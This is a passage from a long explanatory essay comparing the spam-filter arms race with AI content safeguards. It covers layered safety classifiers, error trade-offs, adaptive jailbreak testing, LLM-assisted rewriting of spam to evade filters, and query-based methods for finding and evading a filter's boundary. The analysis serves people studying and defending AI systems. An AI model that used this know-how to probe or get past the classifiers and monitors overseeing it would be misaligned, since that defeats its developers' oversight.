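# What the Spam Filtering Arms Race Teaches About AI Content Safeguards

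## What spam filters and AI safeguards have in common

Spam is unwanted messages sent in bulk, usually to sell something or to defraud. Email providers have filtered it since the 1990s, and senders have studied the filters and changed their methods in response. Companies that run generative AI now have a similar problem. Some users want output that the companies forbid, such as help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and they look for wordings that will produce it. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent this, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past them.

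*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a long review of the research, defines spam as unwanted communication meant for an indiscriminate target "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery". So efforts to block spam are part of its definition. Spam has to evade filters that are built to recognise it, so both keep changing. Similarly, a wording counts as a jailbreak only because some safeguard would otherwise have stopped the request, and it stops being one when the developer finds a way to block it.

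### Where the checks sit

A spam filter usually runs at the receiving end, on the email provider's server or the recipient's own computer. It sends messages that pass to the inbox and the rest to a quarantine folder, usually labelled "junk" or "spam", which most people seldom open. The filter can use the text of the message, facts about the sender, shared lists of known bad servers and its record of earlier mail. Recipients also correct it by reporting spam that reached the inbox or moving good mail out of quarantine, and many filters learn from these corrections.

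A request to a chatbot goes through more stages. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the usual arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the user's prompt and LLM is the large language model that answers it. One filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and another checks the answer before it reaches the user. These filters are safety classifiers, separate programs that block text they score as harmful. The developer also trains the model itself to decline forbidden requests, which is called refusal training.

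OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes in detail such a system in commercial use. A fast classifier scans each conversation for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it finds one of these topics, a slower model trained to reason about the company's rules examines the response and can block it. For riskier uses, another set of classifiers reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. If these classifiers detect signs that harmful output is coming, the system pauses the answer until a further check clears or blocks it. OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. This matters for any defence in depth, which layers several imperfect defences so that an attacker must defeat all of them. Two layers that each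 miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their failures are independent.

Account checks look beyond a single conversation. OpenAI reviews accounts more closely once they collect enough warnings, and its responses range from stricter refusals to a ban. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar system at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic also condenses many interactions into summaries and examines the account as a whole, because some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, looks harmless when each message is read alone. According to Anthropic's help pages, its Opus 5 model may pass a suspicious cybersecurity request to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. This is a little like the junk folder, because the user gets a worse service but doesn't lose it altogether.

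### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or harmful and harmless requests. Most classifiers score each input and label it spam or harmful if the score is above a threshold. A false positive is a legitimate message or harmless request that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a spam message or harmful request that it lets through. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is actually spam or harmful.

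In this invented example, a mailbox holds 1,000 messages, 600 of them spam (a base rate of 60%) and 400 legitimate. The filter scores each message from 0 to 1. The table shows the same filter's results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Spam blocked | Spam delivered (false negatives) | Good mail delivered | Good mail blocked (false positives) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 594 | 6 | 380 | 20 | 97.4% |
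| 0.90 | 576 | 24 | 396 | 4 | 97.2% |
| 0.99 | 540 | 60 | 400 | 0 | 94.0% |

Raising the threshold saves more good mail but lets in more spam. Accuracy, the share of all messages sorted correctly, is highest in the top row, but few people would choose that row because it loses twenty good messages. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper on filtering live email, Tom Fawcett (2004) assumed for illustration that losing a good message is about ten times as bad as seeing a spam. At that ratio, the total harm in the three rows is 206, 64 and 60 units, which reverses their ranking by accuracy. Fawcett also reports an argument from Ken Schneider of the filtering company BrightMail that if a filter loses even a little good mail, people have to start checking the junk folder, so the filter saves them nothing.

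An AI developer worried about catastrophe may weight the two errors the other way. If a missed harmful request is ten times as bad as a wrongly blocked harmless one, the weighted error totals for the same rows are 80, 244 and 600, and the lowest threshold is best. Anthropic reasoned like this when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company accepted that it would probably frustrate legitimate biologists, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

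Changing a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a developer who wants to reduce both needs a better classifier. Engineers show this with a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the two error rates against each other at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the filter to another point on the same curve, so lowering both error rates requires a better curve. If the curves of two filters cross, each filter is better at some settings.

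When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the safeguards on OpenAI's models, it found what looks like a trade-off. GPT-6 Astra allowed 17.1% of the requests it should have refused (false negatives), about half the 33.8% allowed by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of benign requests (false positives), up from 1%. Because the model changed along with its safeguards, these figures don't show how much of the difference came from a stricter setting and how much from a better classifier. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on the proportion of requests that are dangerous, which is far lower than the proportion of email that is spam.

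### Why yesterday's accuracy is a poor guide

All of this assumes that future traffic will resemble the test traffic. Researchers have often tested spam filters by dividing one collection of messages into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, then repeating until each part has been used for testing. As Cormack points out, this procedure assumes that spam does not change over time.

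Fawcett gave several reasons why it does. The base rate moves, to begin with. In one person's mail over a single month, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. Fawcett worked out what this does to comparisons between filters, using a quantity that combines the base rate with the costs of the two errors:

p(spam) × cost(FN) / [p(spam) × cost(FN) + p(legitimate) × cost(FP)]

Here p is a share of the traffic, FN a false negative and FP a false positive. The quantity runs from 0 to 1, and which of two filters does less harm through its errors can depend on the mailbox's value. With good mail worth ten times as much as avoided spam, the value ranged from 0.04 to 0.47 in that one month. A filter that does better in a test may therefore do worse a week later, when the mix of mail has changed.

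The content of spam also drifts over time. In April 2003, sellers of "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards flooded inboxes with advertisements, and soon afterwards the words peculiar to that campaign had lost most of their value as signs of spam. This drift would happen even if spammers knew nothing about filters. But many spammers were adaptive attackers, people who change their method in response to the defence in place, and a more effective filter gave them more reason to change. Once filters looked for telltale words, for example, spammers broke up or disguised those words.

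Tests of AI safeguards show the same weakness. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested defences on two small, freely downloadable models, first against a fixed list of attack prompts and then against an automated attacker allowed ten attempts at each of 300 harmful tasks. The strongest defence hardened every prompt and checked every answer. On one of the models, the fixed list got past it 9.7% of the time and the automated attacker 45.0%. Most of the difference came from repeated attempts, since an attacker that never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41 of a sample of 100 tasks. On harmless prompts written to look harmful, the defence also raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 9.6% to 19.6%. Commercial systems are much larger and have more layers, so these percentages will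 not carry over to them, but the gap between the two kinds of test is more likely to.

An earlier version of the same defence relied on one classifier. To spare ordinary users, the researchers applied the hardening only to prompts that the classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of all the successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and applied the hardening to every prompt, accepting that this would affect ordinary users too.

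Xin and colleagues ran well-known jailbreak techniques through the whole pipeline and found that at least one of the filters they tried could detect nearly all of them. Earlier studies, which attacked the model alone, therefore probably overstated the danger. But the inventors of those techniques designed them to defeat models, mostly without filters in mind, so the finding applies only to attackers who have not yet adapted to filters.

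OpenAI runs both fixed and adaptive tests on the model with its other safeguards switched off. On a fixed set of high-risk biology attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Part of the difference comes from the choice of prompts, which attacking programs had written to beat earlier models. The adaptive test is harder to pass because the attacker can change strategy in response to the model's answers, and the model must give no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts.

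### Who has made the comparison

Several writers have compared AI safeguards with older contests in computer security, and they draw different lessons. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, argue that safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a finished model to refuse, has become a cat-and-mouse game in which developers patch each jailbreak as it appears but leave many similar ones open. Defenders cannot stay ahead, they say, because attacks need few resources and defences need many. They note that for 22 months, one short phrase continued to defeat the instructions developers had given OpenAI's models.

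Their examples come from general cybersecurity rather than spam. The most telling is memory corruption, a family of attacks on programs written in languages such as C. Decades of patches did little to stop these attacks, and the lasting fix was to use languages that make the underlying errors nearly impossible. They predict that attackers will keep winning against language models until developers find an equally principled design.

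In a 2026 article republished by the website 150sec, Gautham Koorma calls spam one of the first real stress tests for machine learning under attack, and links nearly every spamming trick of the period to a modern attack on AI. He traces the doctored images that fool image classifiers back to spammers' practice of padding messages with innocent words. In his account, repeated queries to commercial AI systems descend from the hidden pixels that spammers used to learn which messages had arrived. Spammers also corrupted filters' training data, as attackers now corrupt the web pages from which language models learn. Koorma says the inbox eventually stabilised, though the attacks never stopped and nobody found a filter immune to them.

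AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, a 2026 post announcing a competition in attacking and defending chatbots, goes further and treats permanent maintenance as normal for the field. No model will be right every time, so the important measures are how long attackers need to find a way through and how fast the defender responds. According to the post, the first AI security engineers were the spam teams at companies such as Google, Facebook and Sophos. Pedram Keyani, a founding member of Facebook's site integrity team in 2007, now works at OpenAI. Jake Brill also works there, running product work on fraud and account abuse after almost a decade at Facebook, according to AI Council's *Jake Brill*, a speaker profile.

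Two careers don't prove that the methods transfer, but spam filters and AI safeguards do work under similar conditions. AI Village observes that machine-learning filters suit a service with heavy traffic, most of it legitimate, and some potential for abuse. With little traffic, an operator could admit only trusted people. OpenAI similarly reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity and biology features for vetted users.

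Williams-King and colleagues think endless repair cannot be good enough, at least for systems whose failure would be catastrophic. Spam is a useful test of the opposite view, because nobody replaced email with something safer, yet it remained usable.

### Four questions for each case

We can compare spam filters and AI safeguards by asking the same questions about each, starting with what the attacker wants. Cormack writes that spam can be profitable even if only one recipient in ten thousand responds, or fewer, so a spammer needs to send a lot of it. A person who wants help with a weapon needs good answers, but perhaps not many. OpenAI assumes that such a person would have to come back repeatedly for advice tailored to each step, and that refusals, blocks and bans can wear down the effort.

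Email providers and AI companies can observe different things. An email provider sees the same message arrive in thousands of mailboxes and gets complaints from recipients. An AI company sees whole conversations and the account behind them, but nobody who receives the output of a successful jailbreak has a reason to report it. What attackers can observe also matters. Fawcett suggested in 2004 that defenders might conceal their techniques. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with safeguards against some requests about building language models, on the grounds that users can probe a visible safeguard. It soon made the safeguards visible and called the concealment "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI.

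The third question is how much money, time and skill each move took, how many messages it wrongly blocked, and which side bore the burden. The last question is what ended or slowed the contest, which may not have been a better filter. Fawcett records that one wave of "Nigerian" spam, which asked for help in moving a fortune out of a bank account, declined quickly after the people behind it were arrested. Others then took up the idea, and variants kept arriving.

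## Filters that learn from words, and how spammers changed their wording

### Hand-written rules

Until about 2000, most spam filters relied on patterns written by hand. Microsoft Outlook 2000 came with 58 of them. One matched any message whose body contained ",000", a double exclamation mark and a dollar sign. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) tested the patterns on 1,099 messages that one of the researchers had received, 481 of them spam. The patterns caught 53% of the spam and wrongly blocked 13 of the 618 good messages. A filter that learned from examples which words to look for caught 84% of the spam and wrongly blocked about as many good messages.

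SpamAssassin, a free program released in 2001, made rules less crude by giving them weights. Each of its many tests can add points to a message, or subtract them for a feature typical of good mail. The program labels a message spam if the total reaches a threshold, normally 5, which usually requires failing several tests.

Simple rules could work well at first. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) found that looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected, with 1.2% false positives. But over about six months of writing rules, he found the last few percent of spam very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more good mail. He also complained that nobody knew what a SpamAssassin point meant, or how many points a message should get for containing the word "sex".

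The rules also went out of date as the content of spam changed, and spammers could get hold of them. *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, Jeremy Bowers's early reply to Graham, describes how spammers downloaded SpamAssassin, which lists the tests a message has failed, and rewrote their messages until they passed. The program's developers then added new tests, and the spammers repeated the process.

### Graham's filter

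Graham instead wrote a filter that learned which words indicated spam. He used two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail. His program split every message, including the headers that record its sender and route, into words and counted how often each word occurred in each collection. It also counted pieces of web code as words, and "ff0000", the code for bright red, turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

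From these counts the program calculated a spam probability for each word:

p(word) = (b / B) / (b / B + 2g / G)

Here b and g are the number of times the word occurs in spam and in good mail, and B and G are the total messages in each collection. Suppose a word occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 good ones. Its spam probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91. Graham included the 2 in the formula, which doubles the good counts, to reduce false positives. Without it, the probability would be 0.95. He also kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, ignored very rare words, and gave new words a probability of 0.4, which leans slightly toward good mail.

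When a new message arrived, the filter picked out the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5 in either direction. It then combined them:

P(spam) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

The filter treated a message as spam if the result was above 0.9. The formula is a simplified form of Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, so people call these filters Bayesian. It assumes that words occur independently, which is false but makes the calculation simpler. It also leaves out the base rate, the share of all mail that is spam, because that share changed too much from hour to hour in Graham's mail to be useful.

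Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no good mail. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) described an improved version that took account of capital letters, punctuation and where in the message a word appeared. "FREE" in the subject line now had a spam probability of 0.9999, compared with 0.65 for "free" in the body. In one month the filter missed 4 of about 1,750 spams, a catch rate of about 99.75%. By then it had wrongly blocked five of about 7,740 good messages, or 0.06%, though Graham thought the sample too small to trust.

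Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin had published a Bayesian spam filter in 1998, before Graham's, but it caught only 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of good mail. At that rate, someone who receives a hundred good messages a day would lose more than one a day on average. Graham suggested that their filter did worse than his because they had trained it on only 160 spams and 466 good messages, ignored the headers, and done nothing specifically to reduce false positives. He did not rerun their experiment, so we can't tell how much each of these mattered. It probably also helped that Graham's filter had learned from his own mail. Plenty of his real mail mentioned the programming language Lisp and no spam did, so the word was strong evidence that a message was good.

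### The good word attack

Graham's formula gives innocent words as much influence as suspicious ones. This protects a friend's message that mentions sex, because the rest of its words are likely to be innocent. But it also lets a spammer lower a message's score just by adding innocent words.

In Graham's collection, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. The table shows how a message containing both is affected when a spammer adds innocent words, each with a probability of 0.05. The odds are the product of the probabilities divided by the product of their complements, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1.

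| Words the filter sees | Odds of spam | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spam words | 3,201 to 1 | 0.9997 | Blocked |
| With one innocent word | 168 to 1 | 0.994 | Blocked |
| With two innocent words | 8.9 to 1 | 0.899 | Delivered |
| With three innocent words | 0.47 to 1 | 0.32 | Delivered |

Each innocent word divides the odds by 19, so two of them are just enough to get the message past the filter. In a good word attack, the spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail. Spam can also contain such words by accident. One advertisement for web hosting got past Graham's filter because it contained "perl", "python" and "morris", the name of a friend of his.

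A real spam is harder to get past the filter than the one in the table, because the filter looks at only the fifteen words with the most extreme spam probabilities. If a message already has fifteen words at 0.99, adding words at 0.05 won't change its score. The spammer needs words at 0.01, and in a personal filter those differ from one recipient to the next. Pantel and Lin's filter used every word in the message, and Graham pointed out that a spammer could defeat such a filter by adding a large block of text.

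### Misspellings, hidden text and random words

Spammers also tried to disguise suspicious words by misspelling them. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), Graham reported that this had made their messages easier to catch. In his filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848, but "V1agra" had 0.9998. Some legitimate messages mention Viagra, especially in Graham's mail because he wrote about spam, but almost nobody except a spammer writes "V1agra". The misspelling became stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling once the filter had processed a few messages containing it. A misspelling helps only while it is new, and a spammer would need new ones for nearly every suspicious word in the message.

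Hidden text was harder to handle. An email written in HTML, the code used for web pages, can contain comments that the recipient never sees. If a spammer put a comment in the middle of "free", the recipient saw the whole word, but a filter processing the raw code found two fragments. Graham's filter skipped comments, so it put the word back together. Large email services could not process every message so thoroughly. David Heckerman, who had worked on spam filters at Microsoft since 1997, gave figures from its Hotmail service in a 2007 article with Joshua Goodman and Cormack. The share of Hotmail's spam that used comments or other tags to break up words rose from 7% in 2003 to 15% in 2004. Over the same period, the share that used a similar trick, writing ordinary letters as numerical codes, fell from 5% to nothing. Legitimate senders rarely encode ordinary letters, so filters could easily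 detect the trick, and spammers dropped it.

Other spammers padded their messages with random dictionary words or passages from books and news articles. Graham found that neither worked very well. Most of the dictionary words had never appeared in his mail, so the filter treated them as roughly neutral, and the borrowed passages didn't look much like the mail he received. Invented sender names helped the filter, because no stranger who wrote to him for legitimate reasons was called Krystal or Louella.

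### How many good words a spammer needs

In 2004 Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested padding more systematically. They added between 10 and 400 words to a very short spam that contained only a link and one line about removing spyware. At each length they made 1,000 versions with random dictionary words and 1,000 with common English words, leaving out any that were typical of spam. They sent these to SpamBayes, a Bayesian filter that could also label a message "unsure", and CRM114, which looked at sequences of words as well as single ones.

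CRM114 blocked every version. SpamBayes accepted 943 of the 1,000 messages as good mail when each contained 100 common words. With 100 random dictionary words, it accepted none but classified 978 as unsure. With 400 dictionary words, it accepted 858. So random words could work, at least against this filter and in large numbers. Wittel and Wu thought other tests might have found random words useless because of the mail used for training or the way each filter scored messages.

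*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) used far more data, 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or good mail. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on these messages. Naive Bayes, like Graham's method, weighs each word by how often it occurs in spam and in good mail. Maximum entropy adjusts the weights of all the words together to sort the training messages as accurately as possible. Both filters add up the weights of a message's words and compare the total with a threshold, so Lowd and Meek could estimate how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

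| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Most frequent in ordinary English | 898 | 845 |
| Frequent in English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| By sending test messages to the filter | 29 | 9 |

The results varied with the collection of English text that supplied the words, so the table gives the best result for each method. Random words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spams already contained them. The third method needed only public collections of news articles, online discussions and spam, with no access to the filter. The fourth required more than 60,000 test messages.

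The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter on ordinary mail, at the same false positive rate. But it gave some innocent words very large weights, so a spammer who could find those words could evade it with fewer of them. A developer who compared the filters only on ordinary mail would have chosen the one that was easier to defeat. Both filters were set to a very high false positive rate of 10%, although some of those errors came from users' mistaken labels. In a brief trial at 5%, the filters were even more vulnerable.

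*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) found that chosen words still work better than random ones against a newer system, a simple detector for malicious instructions hidden in email. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) found that minor substitutions, changes in spacing and a short innocent phrase had little effect on a spam classifier built on DistilBERT, a small neural language model. That study tried only mild changes and warns against concluding that such classifiers are robust in general.

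Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They padded the spam in half of their test messages, added those messages to the training data with extra weight, and tested the filters on the other half. Before retraining, the strongest attack reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before the attack. Wittel and Wu had seen much less benefit from retraining SpamBayes, and 735 of the 1,000 messages padded with 100 common words still got through. But they had retrained it only on the original spam, without the padding, so it seems that a filter has to learn from the disguised messages. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that a provider could retrain its filter faster than spammers could find new words.

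Hotmail's experience suggests that speed was the difficulty. According to Heckerman and his co-authors, Microsoft trained its first filter on mail from 20 people and then did not update it for many months, which worked while spam was fairly static. By 2007 the company was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message. Filters trained on the latest spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks old. Some new techniques performed well on years of old mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of their release.

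### Filtering as a game

Retraining begins only after spammers have changed their messages. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to calculate those changes in advance. They pointed out that methods for handling ordinary drift don't allow for changes that depend on the filter itself, so they instead treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary.

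The classifier first learns from mail that nobody has disguised. The adversary then studies the classifier and looks for the cheapest set of changes that will get each spam through. Every change has a cost, for example because it makes the message longer or less persuasive. The adversary disguises message x as message x′ only if

W(x, x′) < ΔU

where W is the total cost of the changes and ΔU is what the adversary gains when the filter accepts a spam instead of blocking it.

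The classifier's answer is to reason backwards from the message it receives. It works out which spams the adversary would have turned into that message, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the adversary would send as x′

A message made up of innocent-looking words can therefore still be suspicious, because it is what a spammer would send to get past the original filter.

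Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary naive Bayes filter with a filter that allowed for an adversary, using 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. In one version, the adversary lost 1 unit for each word it added and gained 20 for each spam delivered, so it could add up to 20 words to a spam without a net loss. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spams before they were disguised and all 481 afterwards. The filter that allowed for the adversary missed 93 of the disguised spams and blocked no good mail. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the filter that allowed for the adversary missed 164.

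These results assume that each side knows the other's costs, and that the adversary knows the first filter perfectly but doesn't know it is about to change. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic. Real spammers know less about the filter, but they notice when it changes.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated further rounds, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. When spammers overused one set of good words, the filter stopped treating those words as signs of legitimate mail. The spammers switched to others, the first set no longer appeared in spam, and it became useful again. Something similar may have happened with real spam. In 2007 Heckerman and his co-authors could not tell whether spam was becoming harder to filter or spammers were only rotating their tricks.

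### Whether disguise weakens the message

In this game the defender only has to make a successful disguise cost the spammer more than the delivered message is worth. Graham had made a similar argument in 2002. He called the message the spammers' "Achilles heel", because they could get round other barriers but still had to deliver a sales pitch. If filters recognised sales pitches, spammers would have to tone them down. He expected future spam to be a line of neutral text and a link, and thought it would sell much less.

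Bowers predicted almost the same kind of message but came to the opposite conclusion. If a spam looks like a colleague's note about a proposal, the recipient may have to read it to tell that it's spam. Marking it as spam doesn't help much, because the filter then treats ordinary phrases as signs of spam. Bowers forecast that Bayesian filters would stop working less than a year after they came into wide use.

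Both were right about the form. By August 2003, most of the 0.3% of spam that got past Graham's filter was of this kind. That December, Malayter (2003) reported a run of nonsense sentences with links that changed every time, in *More "spam of the future" lately?*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list. His filter scored them at 10% or less, even though he had trained it on each one. But Bowers was too pessimistic about filtering as a whole. In 2007, according to Heckerman and his co-authors, only a small fraction of spam reached users, although by then email services were also judging the addresses it came from.

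The claim that a disguised pitch sells less is harder to establish. Graham put the response to ordinary spam at 15 per million recipients at best, compared with 3,000 per million for a catalogue sent by post, but he had no figures for toned-down spam. He reasoned that its response rate must be low, because otherwise every spammer would have been sending it. This is plausible, but spammers may not have needed it yet. His argument also applies poorly to padding. A hundred innocent words below an advertisement leave the advertisement intact, so the spammer's only extra work is finding the words, and finding new ones whenever the provider retrains the filter.

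Rewriting the sales pitch itself is harder. Graham asked how anyone could sell a mortgage without using "refinance" (0.9612) or "mortgage" (0.9995), and wrote that software could not do this for spammers because "It would take AI". In 2007 Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues automated part of this rewriting in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*. Their program replaced suspicious words with less suspicious synonyms, and in its most aggressive setting it also altered letters in some words. Out of 100 spam messages, the number that got past SpamAssassin rose from 25 to 32, past Gmail from 15 to 23, and past DSPAM, which relied more heavily on words, from 25 to 56. SpamAssassin held up better partly because it also checked links against lists of known spam sites. A single bad link could add more than 10 points, twice the score needed to block a message.

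In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to make old spam messages sound less like spam, at about 0.17 cents per message. They used only messages that SpamAssassin had previously caught. With most of the headers removed, 101 of 137 rewritten messages (73.7%) got through. With the original headers, only 9.4% did. Replacing only the suspicious words with milder ones got at most 0.4% of messages through.

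The headers made a difference because SpamAssassin, on its default settings, depended on them. Without them it recognised only 189 of 2,091 spams before any rewriting. Graham had included headers in his filter and guessed that they would be harder to disguise than the text, which this experiment supports. It gives less support to the idea that the sales pitch is the spammer's weak point. The rewritten messages scored about 0.8 on a computer measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, so most of the pitch seems to have survived, though nobody tested whether it would still sell anything. The AI models' own safeguards also limited the rewriting. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined between a fifth and a quarter of the requests, and the newer GPT-4o declined nearly 95%.

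So Graham was right about a narrower point than the one he made. Spammers could easily change their wording, and AI has made that even easier, but they still needed a way for buyers to reply. About 95% of Graham's spam contained a link, and he advised filter writers to focus on links because they were the hardest part for a spammer to change. A filter that catches a particular spelling works for a few days or weeks. If a filter catches something the attacker needs, the attacker has to give up some profit to get past it, so the defender benefits even when the message arrives. With a jailbreak, the attacker's equivalent loss would be a less useful answer from the model.

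## How spammers tested filters and corrupted their training data

Spammers can test messages on a filter that learns from mail and note which ones get through. They can also influence what the filter learns, because it learns partly from spam. Between 2004 and 2008, researchers showed that both methods could work, mostly by attacking filters they ran themselves.

### Graham-Cumming's attacks on POPFile

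At a conference at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming described two attacks on POPFile, a free Bayesian filter he had written. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) summarises the results. In one attack, he added random words to a short spam and got no feedback on what happened to it. Only 0.04% of the messages reached the inbox.

In the other, he sent himself the same spam 10,000 times with different random words, and each copy sent back a report if it got through. He trained another Bayesian filter on these reports, and it learned which words were associated with delivery, just as POPFile learned which words were associated with spam. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), the resulting short list included "Berkshire", "Marriott", "wireless", "touch" and "comment", and any one of them was enough to get the spam delivered.

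Graham-Cumming still called this attack impractical. The words worked because his own filter associated them with good mail, so a spammer would have to repeat the tests for every recipient. Stern, Mason and Shepherd pointed out in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004) that spammers had mailing lists of millions of people. At 10,000 tests each, a list of one million addresses would take ten billion messages. One Slashdot reader also objected that thousands of near-identical messages would soon teach the filter to recognise the parts that stayed the same.

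Spammers had easier ways to find words that a particular person's filter would treat as good. In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported looking at the uncommon words near his email address online. His filter treated about 40% of them as "pure ham", or signs of good mail. Spammers already used programs to collect addresses from web pages, and those programs could have collected the nearby words too. Another contributor had occasionally seen spammers reply to something the recipient had posted publicly and keep the original text, so the reply almost certainly contained the right vocabulary. But this took much more work than sending one message to millions of people, and the contributor thought it made a poor sales pitch.

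### Tracking images

The copies in Graham-Cumming's test contained tracking images, also known as web bugs or web beacons. An HTML email can include a picture stored on the sender's server, which the mail program requests when the recipient opens the email. If every copy uses a different web address for its picture, the request shows the sender which copy someone opened. The picture can be too small to see.

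Spammers were already using these images for a simpler purpose. Malayter (2003), in *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters*, explained that a web bug in one padded spam would let the sender confirm that the address was valid and that someone had viewed the message.

In response, mail programs stopped loading pictures automatically. Outlook Express began blocking them in 2004, with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, in messages from anyone outside the user's address book. Microsoft's explanation, which the programmer Jeff Atwood quotes in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, was mainly about preventing spammers from confirming addresses, but the change also prevented them from learning which messages had passed the filter. It inconvenienced users little, since it blocked no mail and only delayed pictures from strangers.

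Blocking images works best for a filter that serves one person. If millions of people share a filter, a spammer can open an account with the same provider, send test messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. Graham-Cumming advised denying spammers all feedback, including error messages from mail servers, but a public webmail service can't do that, because some of its users may be spammers.

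### Finding a filter's boundary from its answers

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) works out how many tests a spammer would need if they could send a filter any message and see whether it was blocked. The spammer knows which features, such as words, the filter might use, but not how it weights them. They start with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts.

The spammer also has an ideal message, the one that would sell best if it arrived. Any change to it has a cost:

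a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

x is the message the spammer sends, and x* is the ideal one. xᵢ is the value of feature i in the message (1 if a word is present, 0 if absent), and aᵢ is the penalty for changing it. Removing the product's name, for example, would probably carry a higher penalty than removing most other words. The spammer wants whichever message gets past the filter with the lowest total penalty, and doesn't need to learn anything else about the filter.

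Trying every combination of words is impractical, because each extra word doubles the number of combinations. Lowd and Meek therefore asked whether a spammer could succeed with a number of tests that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. They answered this for linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters, which compare the total weight of a message's features with a threshold.

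If features can take any numerical value, the spammer can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. They first find a message right at the boundary between blocked and accepted. They then change one feature at a time and measure how far it must move before the filter's decision changes, which reveals that feature's relative weight. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

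Words are harder, because a word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a particular word can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so no one knows how to do it quickly in every case. But the spammer doesn't need to know this about every word. If all changes count equally, Lowd and Meek's method always finds a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

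The method starts from the accepted message and makes it more like the ideal spam, one word at a time, as long as the filter still accepts it. It then looks for a single change to the ideal spam that can replace two of the remaining ones, and repeats this until no swap works. At that point, the spammer knows that no disguise with fewer than half as many changes would get through. If one did, at least one of its changes would do more to get the message accepted than some pair of the current changes, and the search would have found that swap.

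Lowd and Meek tried this on naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters trained on their Hotmail data, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. The table gives the medians.

| Filter | Words the spammer could try | Words changed | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
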